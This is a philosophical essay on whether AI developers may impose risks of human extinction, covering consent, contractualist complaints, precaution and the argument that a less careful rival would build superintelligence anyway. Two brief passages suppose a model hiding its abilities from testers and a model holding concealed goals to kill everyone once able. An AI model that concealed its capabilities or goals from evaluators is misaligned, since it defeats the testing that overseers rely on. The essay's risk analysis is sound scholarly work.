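
In 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development. He put his own at 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson reasoned that humanity faces many other threats and that AI might save people from them.

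Häggström warns against applying a limit on acceptable risk to one release at a time. If Altman may take a 2% risk of extinction with GPT-5, he may presumably do the same with GPT-6 and GPT-7, and so may other developers with their models. The chance of surviving 35 such releases is 0.98^35, or about 0.49, so extinction would be slightly more likely than survival. To keep the total risk at 2%, each of the 35 releases could carry a risk of only about 0.06%. If five developers shared the 2% equally, each could impose a risk of about 0.4% across all its releases.

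Aaronson's figure is for AI development as a whole, so this isn't an objection to him. Most releases are small updates that probably carry much less than a 2% risk, while a model that started an intelligence explosion could carry much more. A developer that only checks whether each model is slightly riskier than the last could easily use up the whole 2% without noticing.

Aaronson's figure is also only his own, and a person who would accept a 2% risk can't accept it on behalf of a neighbour who would accept none. Häggström says only that the risk he would accept is far above 10^−30 and far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

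### Consent

In medicine, a doctor has to explain the risks of an operation, and the patient can refuse it. If the same rule applied to AI, everyone would have a veto, and if one person in a million used it, 8,000 people would each block development. Hansson points out that vetoes would also stop much of ordinary life, since residents of a town could forbid each other to drive there or to heat their houses with coal. But Häggström reports that Hansson has also argued that anything less than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because individuals couldn't opt out.

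Medicine can require each patient's consent because a patient who refuses surgery mostly gives up only her own chance of a cure. Someone who vetoed superintelligence would decide for everyone else, including dying people who would gladly take the risk. That is a good reason not to give individuals a veto, and equally a reason not to let one company decide. People also lack the information they would need to consent, because no developer of superintelligence can report past death rates as a surgeon can. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency because they presume she would agree, but most of the people AI endangers could be asked for their consent.

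Geoengineering is a closer comparison. One proposal is to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Häggström considers geoengineering perhaps the best analogy in the literature because it could have enormous effects on virtually everyone. A single country might also be able to do it without other countries' agreement. But the particles would fall out of the air within a few years if the spraying stopped, whereas people might be unable to switch off a superintelligence. People could agree to geoengineering for a trial period and then change their minds, though stopping suddenly would have its own dangers. They might have only one chance to decide about superintelligence, so it seems reasonable to ask for clearer consent than for geoengineering.

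Some philosophers appeal to hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to under ideal conditions. Hansson objects that nobody has shown that people who treat uncertainty differently would agree. A person who wants only to maximise life expectancy might accept a 20% risk of catastrophe, while a more cautious person would refuse a 1% risk.

Häggström looks to collective consent, given through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In 2025 he saw neither condition met. He also cites polls suggesting that most people in Western countries would like to slow the race down, which makes it hard for developers to claim that the public silently approves. Using a chatbot also does not count as consent to a risk of extinction.

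Americans are only about 4% of the people at risk, so even a perfect American election would exclude most of those people, as well as American children. Majorities also can't normally vote to impose a substantial risk of death on a minority. A vote to build superintelligence is easier to defend, because its supporters would share the danger and because people would also die as a result of a refusal if the technology would have saved them. The vote would still need to include far more of the world than the two or three countries where the leading developers are based.

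### Those who decide and those who depend on them

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) recommends identifying who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides about it. The same person can have more than one of these roles, and some combinations are more troubling than others.

In one of Hansson's earlier examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. A repairman can fix the leak, but he has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. Otherwise the factory has to release the gas, and each of 10,000 neighbours will have a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Sending the repairman minimises expected deaths, 0.9 rather than 10, but Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse because it would be unfair to the repairman.

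Extinction would kill AI executives along with everyone else, so the unfairness in AI development lies in who makes the decisions and who gains from them. A small number of executives, investors and officials make the decisions, and many of them would gain far more money and power than other people if things went well. It is somewhat reassuring that they are risking their own lives too, but like the driver who wants to jump the bridge, they are also risking the lives of people who haven't consented.

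Whether it is justifiable to impose a risk on others also depends on the kind of benefit. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering* (Knutsson, 2025) contrasts driving fast to get an injured person to hospital with driving fast to make somebody's pleasure more intense. Both put pedestrians at risk, but only the first seems justifiable, because it prevents something bad. By this standard, an AI developer has a much stronger case for imposing risk to cure cancer than to make a chatbot more entertaining.

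Maheshwari and Nyholm explain the complaint about who decides in terms of domination. They draw on republican political theory, in which people are unfree if they depend on someone else's goodwill. The standard example is an enslaved person whose kind master lets him do as he likes, but who is still unfree because the master could change his mind at any time. In the same way, a company dominates people if it can expose them to danger whenever it wants and nobody can hold it to account.

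Their main example is from Chandler, Arizona, where residents threw rocks at experimental self-driving cars and slashed their tyres in 2018. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his mother complained that nobody had asked whether the family wanted to be "part of their beta test". Companies had moved their tests to Arizona from states like California because its rules were looser. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) apply the idea to AI in general, arguing that people who have no say over a system that affects them depend on those who do, and that the decision-makers are responsible for keeping this dependence from turning into domination.

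This objection applies even if the chance of catastrophe is one in a million and the developers are wise and careful, because everyone else still depends on their staying that way. But it may rule out too much, since people who drive or throw a frisbee in a park also put strangers at some risk without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that these cases may also involve some domination, but that the benefits often outweigh it. A developer could say the same and point to much larger benefits. Domination is therefore a better argument for outside control over developers than for a complete ban. That control would have to work in advance, because no court would be left to punish anyone after an extinction.

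### The Trinity test

People have risked everyone's lives at least once before. Before the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them, including Emil Konopinski and Edward Teller, found that burning air would lose energy faster than nuclear reactions could supply it, so the fire was very unlikely to spread. But they ended their report by noting that the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis, which "makes further work on the subject highly desirable".

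Häggström argues that the people in charge went ahead without knowing that the disaster was impossible. The report's date weakens this argument a little, because it was written in 1946, a year after they went ahead. Its last sentence therefore can't be a warning that they ignored, though it does show that doubts remained. The physicist Hans Bethe remembered the matter differently. In a 1991 interview, quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, he said the calculations had put the question "really at rest".

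The physicists who studied whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere had much better evidence than AI developers do, because they could calculate the margin of safety from known physics. Nobody can make a similar calculation for superintelligence. Häggström sees an eerie likeness between the physicists' report and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources, and that more research was needed. The similar wording proves little, since scientists often ask for more research. The important difference is that OpenAI relied on tests, which can't cover every situation. A clever enough model might also hide its abilities, and testers have to run a model before they know whether that is safe.

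In an example from Hansson, a man checks a revolver and says he knows it is empty, but when someone points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he says no. His answers are consistent because people need more evidence to dismiss a danger when more is at stake. Häggström likewise thinks that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, rather than others having to prove it is large.

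The Trinity test is also a warning that a project started as a race can continue after the original rival is gone. The Americans started theirs because they feared a German bomb. Germany surrendered two months before the test, but the war with Japan was still going on, and the Americans continued the project without consulting the public.

### Doing and allowing

The developers' best reply is that people already risk dying from diseases that superintelligence might cure and from pandemics and wars that it might prevent. Leaving people exposed to these risks may seem as wrong as exposing them to a new one.

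Many deontologists hold that killing is worse than letting die. In Steigleder's theory, rights primarily create negative duties not to do certain things to people and, under certain conditions, positive duties to help them. If a scientist had made a contagious virus that cures heart disease but has a 2% chance of killing everyone, leaving it in the freezer would let heart patients die, while releasing it would risk killing eight billion people. Hardly anyone would let her release it on her own authority, even if doing so raised average life expectancy.

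The distinction matters less when the person at risk is also the one who stands to gain. A surgeon who operates might kill the patient, and one who refuses lets her die, but the surgeon may operate if the patient agrees. Bostrom's comparison with surgery therefore suits people who are dying and want to take the chance, but for a healthy twenty-year-old who doesn't want to, superintelligence would be more like the scientist's virus.

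The reply has more force against a government that bans AI than against a developer that holds back. The developer only fails to help, while the government stops others from helping and so owes the sick a justification. The danger to everybody else could justify the ban, if it is serious enough.

Some infringements of rights are acceptable in an emergency. McCarthy describes someone who suddenly falls ill and takes a life-saving drug from another person's large supply, with no time to ask and no other way to get it. A developer would have to show that its case is similar. It could say that people are dying now, and some deontologists would add that a constraint can give way when enough lives are at stake. But narrower AI systems might find some of the same cures, and in many of Bostrom's scenarios even people who care only about their own life expectancy do better to wait several years. A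 patient with six months to live can't wait that long and has a real complaint about the delay. She may accept a 2% risk for herself, as she might with an experimental drug, but the developer would still have to justify imposing it on everyone else.

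## Whether the risk can be justified to each person

A dying patient and a healthy twenty-year-old may want opposite things from a developer for equally good reasons, so any decision will disappoint one of them. Under Scanlon's contractualist test, the decision is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it.

For Scanlon, people can reasonably object to a principle only because of what it does to them personally, so nobody can object on behalf of the world's total happiness. Different people's objections also cannot be added together. In an example from Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), a contractualist therefore saves Ann from a terminal illness rather than sparing any number of other people a mild headache. The usual defence is that nobody feels the sum of all the headaches. Scanlon counts the people on each side only when the strongest objections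 on both sides are equally strong.

Scanlon held that nobody can reasonably reject a principle because it burdens her if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, calls this the Greater Burden Principle.

### Known and unknown victims

The test is harder to apply when nobody knows who will suffer. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, imagines choosing one of several vaccines to give to a million children, who will otherwise die from a virus. A child's ex ante complaint is her objection to the risk she faces beforehand, so it is small if her chance of death is small. An ex post complaint is the objection of a child who ends up harmed, and it is just as strong even if she was unlikely to be the one harmed.

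| Vaccine | Result | Strongest ex ante complaint | Strongest ex post complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | Certain paralysis of a leg | Paralysis of a leg |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | A 0.1% chance of death | Death |
| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy and 1,000 named children die | Certain death | Death |

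The children's risks under vaccine 2 are independent, so about 1,000 of them will almost certainly die. Someone who compares ex post complaints therefore chooses vaccine 1, which leaves a million children with a paralysed leg. Someone who compares ex ante complaints chooses vaccine 2, which Frick thinks is right. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, as Rüger assumes, vaccine 2 gives each child an expected value of 9.99, compared with 8 under vaccine 1. Every parent who cared only about her own child would therefore choose vaccine 2.

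Scanlon originally preferred the ex post reading because of cases such as a rule that picks a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments. Each person would probably gain from the research and escape the experiments, so the rule might improve everyone's prospects and leave nobody with an ex ante complaint. But ex post complaints also seem to rule out air travel and bridge building, which are almost certain to kill somebody. Scanlon later moved to the ex ante reading. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the choice as a dilemma, because the ex post reading makes most public policy hard to justify, while the ex ante reading may amount to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

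Rüger's main objection to Frick is a case in which a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either shoot at Zeta's box, which is made of ordinary glass, and kill her, or shoot at the other 25 boxes, whose thicker glass will crack and leave the people inside slightly but permanently disfigured. A contractualist would spare Zeta. But if the boxes are opaque, nobody knows who is in the weak one. If the value of a life is 10, or 9.5 with disfigurement and 0 with death, each hostage's expected value is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's view then implies that one hostage should die to spare 25 others a minor injury. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should make that difference, and it is hard to disagree.

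The objection matters for AI because a developer could make a launch easier to justify by not finding out whom it would harm. Frick partly answers it by considering a test that would identify the children a vaccine can't help. He thinks doctors may skip the test if it costs more than anyone could reasonably ask them to spend. That wouldn't excuse a developer that skips a cheap test to save a few weeks.

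### One launch and people of different ages

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful launch of superintelligence adds 20 years to everybody's life and a failed one immediately kills everyone. Someone with *L* years left gains in expectation if the risk of failure, *p*, satisfies

(1 − *p*)(*L* + 20) > *L*

which means that *p* must be below 20/(*L* + 20). This is a simpler version of Bostrom's life-expectancy calculation, applied to one person at a time instead of to the average.

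| Years left without a launch | Highest risk at which she gains | Years she can expect after a launch with a 40% risk | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 18 | +8 |
| 40 | 33% | 36 | −4 |
| 70 | 22% | 54 | −16 |

At a 40% risk, the young have an ex ante complaint against the launch, and the old have one against holding back. A young person would lose about sixteen years of life expectancy from the launch, while an old person would lose eight from holding back, so the young person can reasonably reject the launch. At a 30% risk, the old person would gain eleven years from the launch and the young person would lose seven. The old person's complaint would then be stronger, and the young person would have to accept the launch even though it shortened her life expectancy. The two complaints are equally strong at a risk of one in three.

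Expected years of life are a crude measure of how strong a person's complaint is. Someone might think that a person who has already had a long life has a weaker claim to more years, or that a person close to death has a stronger one. People also differ in how much risk they will accept for the same expected gain. A cautious 80-year-old might turn down a gamble that would increase her expected years according to the table. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, argues that because of such differences, some people could reasonably reject a single risk threshold for everybody.

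The table also leaves out the option of launching later. Suppose five years of safety research would lower the risk from 40% to 10%, and that people know how long they have left. If the developer waits, the old person can expect 5 + (0.9 × 25) = 27.5 years rather than 18, and the young person 81.5 rather than 54. Somebody with only two years left would die during the wait and lose about eleven expected years. That is a serious complaint, but the young person's complaint against an immediate launch is now about 27.5 years, so the developer should wait.

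Taken literally, the ex post reading would forbid the launch at any level of risk, because a young person loses 70 years if it fails, while nobody loses more than 20 if it never happens. That is as implausible as a ban on bridges, so some philosophers take probability into account. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, discounts an ex post complaint by the chance that nobody suffers the harm, rather than by the chance that a particular person escapes it. These discounts differ enormously for vaccine 2, where each child is very unlikely to die but somebody almost certainly will. In the case of extinction, everyone dies or nobody does, so the two discounts are equal.

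The two readings differ again on smaller catastrophes. Suppose one launch has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people, and another is certain to help terrorists kill 80 million, though nobody can predict who. Each person's risk is 1% in both cases, so the ex ante complaints are the same. Ex post, the second launch is much worse, because 80 million people have the full complaint of someone who was killed. A consequentialist who counts future generations would consider the first launch much worse.

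*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a third reading, which discounts complaints by the objective risk instead of by the risk estimated from what people know. If a finished model already has goals that will lead it to kill everyone once it has the chance, the objective risk may be close to 100%, even if the developer, not knowing those goals, estimates it at 10%. Complaints against the developer would then keep nearly their full weight. If the model is safe, nobody has much of a complaint. But a developer can't act on a risk it doesn't know, so this reading is more useful for judging a launch afterwards than for deciding whether to launch.

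Suikkanen prefers to count both the harm people suffer and the risks they have to live under. On his view, people who survive a reckless launch can still object to it, though less strongly than those it would have killed.

### A developer's fear of losing

Developers seldom defend a risky launch on life expectancy alone. They also say that a rival will win if they wait. Losing would be a burden on a company's founders, staff and investors, and contractualists have to count it. It could outweigh a one-in-a-billion risk to other people, just as the interests of an airline's passengers and staff outweigh the tiny risk to the people it flies over. But a 5% risk of death takes three and a half years off the life expectancy of someone with 70 years left. A founder who loses his company keeps his life and probably a good deal of money, and he can't strengthen his complaint by adding his investors'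 losses to his own.

Scanlon's test also applies to principles for everyone to follow, which makes fear of a rival a weaker excuse for racing. A principle that allowed developers to race whenever they feared a rival would allow them all to race, since each one's racing gives the others a reason for fear. In the earlier example with two developers, both would then race, although even they would be better off if both held back. It is hard to think of anyone who could reasonably reject a principle of restraint in favour of one that allows racing.

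A developer may answer that its rival won't follow any such principle, and some of the people exposed to the risk may also fear the rival's victory. Someone who would spend her life under a dictatorship if the rival won has a strong personal objection to the developer's restraint, regardless of the developer's profits. But people in the rival's country might fear the developer's victory just as much, and a farmer in Malawi may have no reason to prefer either. So a developer that cites its rival has to explain what the rival's victory would do to the people it is putting at risk, including those outside its own country, and not just to its shareholders.

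### People who would never be born

Future generations are a problem for contractualists because today's choices affect who will exist. Suppose a rushed launch leaves the world much poorer and more dangerous for centuries without killing everyone. It would also change when people met and had children, so within a few generations nobody alive would have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, they can't say that the launch made them worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

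Some contractualists reply that a person can wrong somebody without making her worse off. Rahul Kumar, for example, thinks people owe a certain amount of care to whoever comes after them. On that view, the survivors of the rushed launch could complain that developers were careless with the world the survivors would live in. But this doesn't help with extinction, because nobody would be left to complain.

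In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, Frick (2020) argues that our reasons to give people good lives depend on their existing. Similarly, someone who makes a promise has a reason to keep it, but nobody has a reason to make promises just so they can keep them. If Frick is right, developers owe a safe world to anyone who will live in it, but they don't owe anyone existence.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns asked in 2017 what would be wrong with human extinction on Scanlon's theory. Extinction would prevent enormous numbers of people from being born and would end civilisation, but neither gives anybody a personal complaint. It might also kill living people early or painfully, or make them miserable because they knew that nobody would follow them, and they could complain about these harms. Extinction would therefore wrong nobody if everyone freely chose not to have children and didn't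 mind the result. Extinction through AI, however, would kill eight billion people who had made no such choice. If it came without warning, nearly all the wrong would lie in those deaths, because nobody would have time to grieve for the future.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge the assumption that people who are never born cannot have claims. Parfit had suggested that existence can be good for a person even though it isn't better for her than never existing. But if that gives possible people a claim to exist, couples who use contraception seem to owe an explanation to the children they don't have. Most contractualists would rather base the value of the future on something other than the claims of possible people.

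Frick thinks humanity has value for its own sake, as a great work of art might, and that valuing it properly includes wanting it to survive. Since this is an impersonal reason, nobody can use it to reject a principle under Scanlon's test. But Scanlon only meant his test to cover what people owe to each other, so a contractualist can still think that risking extinction is wrong for this further reason. Finneron-Burns notes in a later paper, *‘Humanity’*, that philosophers use the word in many different ways. AI might be able to carry humanity on if the word means a civilisation of thinking beings, but not if it means the human species.

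### Small reductions in a shared risk

In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran grants future people the same complaints as living people but argues that contractualists should still reject most longtermism. Longtermism is the view that we should often do whatever most improves the prospects of people in the far future.

In her other paper, a philanthropist called Arthur can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or fund AI security research. The research would lower the risk of a deadly AI catastrophe in a country of 100 million people from one in a million to one in two million. This would save 50 lives in expectation, five times as many as the treatment. But each patient can object to near-certain death, while each citizen can object only to missing a one-in-two-million reduction in their risk. Contractualists don't add complaints together,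 so on their view Arthur should pay for the treatment.

The ex post reading doesn't justify the research either. If each citizen's risk were independent, Arthur could tell the patients that about 50 other people would live because of his decision. But with a single shared catastrophe, there is no outcome in which 50 people die, and he can be almost certain that the research will save nobody. Curran thinks work on the far future nearly always has this problem because people today can change its prospects only very slightly.

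AI developers could affect the risk to people alive now by whole percentage points, which makes their case very different in scale. Even so, a person facing certain death has a stronger complaint than anyone facing a 1% risk. A strict contractualist with a limited budget would therefore save one dying patient before cutting everybody's risk of extinction by one percentage point, even though the cut would save 80 million lives in expectation. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* draws a similar conclusion for charitable giving, with the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which pays for mosquito nets, as its example.

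Many people will think this counts against contractualism. Curran gives an example that strengthens the worry. A volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing the ten million people in a city, and a government can either protect them or pay to treat Donald, who is dying in another city. By the same reasoning, the government should treat Donald and leave the city unprotected. She replies that governments protect many places from many hazards, and the whole programme is very likely to save somebody eventually. Her reply seems right for volcanoes, but it doesn't work for extinction, which can happen only once. A safety programme that removed a 20% risk of extinction would still have an 80% chance of making no difference.

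Other philosophers allow complaints to be added up if each is strong enough compared with the one on the other side. On Curran's test, a complaint is strong enough if a person may refuse to bear the smaller burden to spare someone else the larger one. If Harry sees a child choking across a road, he has to cross to help, even though he has a tiny chance of being hit by a car. So a tiny risk of death doesn't count against a likely death, even when millions of people face that tiny risk. A 20% risk surely does count, since hardly anyone would say that Harry must take a one-in-five chance of dying to save a stranger, but it is less clear whether a 1% risk does.

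None of this excuses a developer that creates the risk. Arthur has to choose between two groups he could help, whereas a developer that slows down to run more tests usually gives up sales or market position and doesn't deprive ten patients of medicine.

### Preparing for the worst case

John Rawls, the political philosopher whose work shaped Scanlon's, imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their place in society. He thought they would use the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule would be absurd in everyday life, since nobody could cross a road to buy lunch if they might be killed on the way. Rawls therefore limited it to special conditions.

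The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used the same conditions to defend a precautionary principle for environmental threats. According to Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, many people deny that there is a single consistent precautionary principle, but a version restricted to possible catastrophes is gaining support. Gardiner's version applies when four conditions hold:

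1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people choosing care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that those people can't accept.
4. All the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The spread of experts' estimates shows that the probabilities are unreliable. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* notes that people can focus on the worst case because they lack precise probabilities, or because they give bad outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. Only the first reason depends on ignorance, and experts aren't completely ignorant about AI. Those who disagree about the size of the risk can still agree that very fast progress increases it.

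An AI catastrophe also seems realistic enough. Hopster reports that scholars of the precautionary principle agree it applies only to threats that are a real possibility. Without this condition, the principle defeats itself, because someone can always imagine a way for the precaution to cause a disaster. Neil Manson made this objection with the example of a God who punishes people for being too careful. Concern about AI has a much firmer basis, including abilities such as hacking that companies already train into their models.

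The second condition, that people care little about the gains, depends on the person and the gain. On Jones's usual assumptions, even infinite wealth wouldn't be worth a large risk of death to a well-off American, who already has a good life and could do without the extra. A patient whom superintelligence might cure isn't in that position, and neither is someone in extreme poverty, so the condition fails for them.

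A bigger problem is that holding back doesn't guarantee a minimum. Without superintelligence, an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war could still kill everyone, and a less careful rival might launch its own system. Extinction is therefore a realistic worst outcome of launching now, launching later and never launching, so maximin gives no reason to prefer any of them. To choose, a person has to estimate how likely extinction is under each option, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

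The principle works better for a narrower choice, such as whether to launch this year or after two more years of testing. Most people give up little by waiting two years, the main exception being those who will die in that time. At the illustrative rate of 0.1% a year used earlier, other dangers would add only about 0.2 percentage points to the risk of extinction. The choice is again hardest when there is a reckless rival, because waiting may then be riskier than launching.

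*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a firmer conclusion about governments. It uses the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle to argue that the worst case for AI is bad enough to justify regulation without conclusive evidence of the danger. Sunstein adds that governments should choose the cheapest effective ways to reduce a risk, which favours required tests over a permanent ban if the tests would work. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* also cites a European court that interpreted precaution as putting public health and safety ahead of economic interests. That ranking would settle a dispute between public safety and a developer's market share, though not one between a patient and a healthy person.

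### Stricter and laxer than expected value

In the hypothetical launch, contractualism can permit either more or less risk than expected value does. Suppose everyone has either 10 or 70 years left. A consequentialist who counts only living people adds up all their expected years, so the acceptable risk depends on how many people are in each group. A contractualist using ex ante complaints compares one old person with one young person, so the limit is the same whatever the size of each group.

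| Population | Highest acceptable risk on total expected years | Highest acceptable risk on ex ante complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Nine in ten have 10 years left | 56% | 33% |
| Half have 10 years left | 33% | 33% |
| Nine in ten have 70 years left | 24% | 33% |

Compared with a consequentialism that counts only people alive now, contractualism is stricter about risk in the mostly old population, because it protects the young minority, and laxer in the mostly young one. It is far laxer than a consequentialism that also counts future generations.

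A more troubling case is a launch that would give 20 more years to one patient who is about to die, and nothing to anybody else. If the launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone, her life expectancy rises by 16 years, while a healthy person with 70 years left loses 14. She would therefore have a stronger complaint against not launching than anyone else would have against launching. If complaints are compared one against one, hers outweighs those of eight billion people, even though the launch would kill 1.6 billion of them in expectation.

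Frick faces a smaller version of this problem. In his example, a mining company can either rescue Jones, who is trapped, or spend the money on making the mine safer, which would lower every other miner's risk of death from 3% to 1%. Frick would rescue Jones if there were 100 other miners. With 1,000, the rescue would lead to 20 more expected deaths among them, and Frick admits that his theory goes too far in still favoring it. He would count a much greater loss of life as a separate reason against the rescue. Rüger finds this too convenient, because if Frick can turn to utilitarianism whenever his theory gives the wrong answer, the theory itself does little to determine what is right.

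A better solution is to add up complaints of similar strength. Fourteen years is close enough to sixteen that we should add the healthy people's complaints together, and eight billion of them easily outweigh the patient's. Headaches and investors' lost profits still wouldn't count against her life.

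## The argument that a worse developer would build it anyway

A developer that can't justify a risky launch to the people it endangers has another reply. It can say that they would be in even more danger if it left the field to its rivals. This is a replaceability argument, which defends an act on the grounds that someone else would otherwise do it, perhaps worse. The AI version has four premises:

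1. Somebody will build superintelligence whether or not this developer does.
2. A careful developer is less likely to cause a catastrophe than the careless one that would otherwise win.
3. The total risk is lower if the careful developer joins the race.
4. If joining a dangerous project lowers the total risk, it is permissible to join.

If all four are true, a careful developer may join. On a stronger version of the fourth premise, it has a duty to.

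Founders of AI companies have reasoned this way for more than a decade. In a 2015 email that later became public in a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They helped found OpenAI that year as a careful alternative to Google. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI, partly because they wanted a company that took safety more seriously, and the two companies became rivals.

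In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains that one company shows that careful practices are possible, and competition for staff and customers then pushes the others to copy them. He denies that the strategy means building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He thinks it can make the risk from AI lower than if Anthropic didn't exist.

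### How much extra risk cancels the benefit

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless winner would bring a 20% risk of catastrophe and a careful one 10%. If the careful developer stays out, the risk is 20%. If it joins, it has a 30% chance of winning, but it also adds *d* percentage points to the risk whoever wins, because every other developer now has one more rival to outrun. The risk becomes

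(0.3 × 10) + (0.7 × 20) + *d* = 17 + *d*

so joining helps only if *d* is below 3 points. That limit depends on the other numbers. Each row of the table changes only what it mentions.

| Assumption | Joining helps if *d* is below |
|---|---|
| The original numbers | 3 points |
| The careful developer has only a 10% chance of winning | 1 point |
| Competition pushes the careful developer's own risk up to 15% | 1.5 points |
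| The "careful" developer is really no safer than its rivals | 0 |
| Rivals copy its precautions, which lowers their risk to 18% | 4.4 points |
| Rivals copy its precautions, and it has no chance of winning | 2 points |

A company that never wins can still do some good if its rivals copy its safety practices, and the race to the top relies on this. But a company that wrongly believes it is careful makes things worse by joining, however small *d* is.

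Even if somebody will build superintelligence eventually, the timing matters. Suppose safety research lowers the risk by a tenth each year, as in one of Bostrom's scenarios. If the new developer's arrival brings the launch forward by eighteen months, the 17% risk rises to nearly 20%, which removes almost all the benefit of joining.

Nobody has measured how much any one company has sped up the field. Amodei concedes that there is "a real tension" because a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also accelerates them. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Amodei also says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors, at Anthropic and elsewhere. This doesn't show that Anthropic caused the acceleration,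 since its rivals were doing the same thing, but it is hard to believe that the leading company adds almost nothing to the field's speed.

The number of existing competitors probably matters too. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, when enmity is at its highest, *µ* is 2, and no team knows its own or any other team's capability, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 0% to 33%, while an eleventh raises it only from 80% to 82%. If real races are at all similar, "they were racing anyway" is a much better excuse for a latecomer than for the company whose entry set off the race. But a latecomer is also less likely to win, so the expected benefit of its joining is smaller.

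### Whether safety practices spread

Amodei's main evidence that Anthropic influences other companies comes from recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that once a few candidates have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This explanation of how the pressure works is plausible, but it is Amodei's own, and it doesn't show how much safer the other companies became.

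In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the effect but suspects that it rests partly on a misunderstanding. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise what Anthropic is proud of, so its rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about those things.

Published safety policies are better evidence because outsiders can check the dates. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published comparable documents by May 2024. But the British government had also asked companies for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example doesn't fully explain why they followed. Companies can also drop their commitments. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic has removed its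 pledge to halt development if it fails to control the risks. If rivals copy a leader's precautions, they may also weaken their own when the leader does.

A newer case is more encouraging. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. By November it had begun working with them, and a White House accord had advocated similar steps for the whole industry. A company's example may therefore do more good by showing governments what they can reasonably demand than by shaming competitors.

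Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic's strategy makes its rivals run two races, one to better practices and one to superintelligence. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he thinks even the best current practices are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If so, the first race gains too little to justify the second. This objection challenges the second premise. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, the careful developer's risk may be 19% rather than 10%, and joining would then help only if *d* were below 0.3 points. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence supports Mowshowitz's objection.

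Mowshowitz also notes Amodei's own point that a company in second place can still raise other companies' standards, though less strongly. Staying slightly behind the leader would therefore keep some of that influence while speeding up development less. A company that insists on being first needs another reason, which its investors can always provide.

### George the chemist

Suppose the sum does favour joining, with *d* at 1 point, so that the risk falls from 20% to 18%. Many people would still reject the fourth premise. The title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* summarises their objection. The obvious reply is that one company's refusal to make the product doesn't stop it from existing, and philosophers have debated this reply since the 1970s.

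The best-known example of this argument comes from Bernard Williams's "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health, has small children and can't find work. An older chemist offers him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

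Utilitarians think George should obviously take the job. Williams replies that this leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. The replaceability argument leaves out the same idea. With the numbers above, the careful developer would have roughly a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe itself, while reducing the chance that somebody else causes one. If people are more responsible for their own acts than for other people's, we can't simply subtract one risk from the other.

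An AI developer's situation differs from George's, and most of the differences weaken the developer's case. George would do some good by working slowly, but a developer that wants to win, or to lead by example, has to work at least as fast as its rivals. In a comparable position, George would have to invent better nerve gas than anybody else to keep his influence over the laboratory.

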